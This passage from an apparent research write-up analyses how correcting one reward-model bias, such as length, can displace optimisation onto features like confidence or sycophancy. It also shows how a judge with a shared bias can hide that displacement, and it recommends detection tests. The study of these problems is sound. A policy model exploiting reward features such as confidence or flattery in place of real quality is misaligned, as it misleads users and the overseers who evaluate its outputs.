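Suppose a reward model adds together length, confidence and quality, each normally distributed with a variance of 1, and a correction removes length. With a KL penalty of λ, training against the corrected score instead of the original changes average confidence by −1/λ times the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's responses. The same rule applies to quality. Here are two possible starting policies:

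- In policy A's responses, length has no correlation with confidence and a correlation of −0.5 with quality. The correction raises quality by 0.5/λ and leaves confidence unchanged.
- In policy B's responses, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.1 with quality. The correction raises confidence by 0.5/λ and lowers quality by 0.1/λ.

The correction succeeds with A and displaces the bias with B, but the reward model and test set are the same in both cases, so every score on that test set must be the same too. Lamparth and colleagues prove the general result with a similar construction. Even perfect quality labels for every response in the test set wouldn't help, because the missing information is about responses outside it.

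To detect displacement, researchers can run best-of-N sampling or a short period of training with both the original and the corrected reward model. They then compare the quality of the outputs and measure features that the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with starting policies from two model families. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all the evidence needed to rule out displacement. Twelve came with evidence of better policy outputs but without adequate tracking of other features. Even a complete test can't rule out displacement onto features it doesn't measure.

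### Checking a correction with a judge that shares the bias

Measuring the quality of a policy's outputs requires another evaluator, which may have biases of its own. For policy B with λ = 1, the correction lowers quality by 0.1 and raises confidence by 0.5. A judge that adds 0.3 points for each unit of confidence would score the new outputs 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.05 points higher, so the correction would appear to improve quality. A judge without this bias would score them 0.1 points lower.

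No experiment discussed here tests this directly, but Lamparth and colleagues recommend judging outputs by criteria independent of those behind the reward, and their own experiment shows why. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the TriviaQA answers only by whether each matched a known answer, so a confident tone had little opportunity to influence it. A judge comparing two open-ended responses would have had no known answer to check them against.

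Adjusting a judge's win rates for length, as AlpacaEval does, reduces the influence of length. It doesn't solve the problem of displaced bias, which would appear in a different feature.

Researchers should therefore test a judge before relying on it, using counterfactual pairs for the features that a correction might increase. In Soumik's tests, for example, GPT-4o was close to neutral on both length and Markdown but was one of the three judges that strongly preferred flattering responses. It might be a reasonable check for increased Markdown after a length correction, but a poor one for increased flattery.
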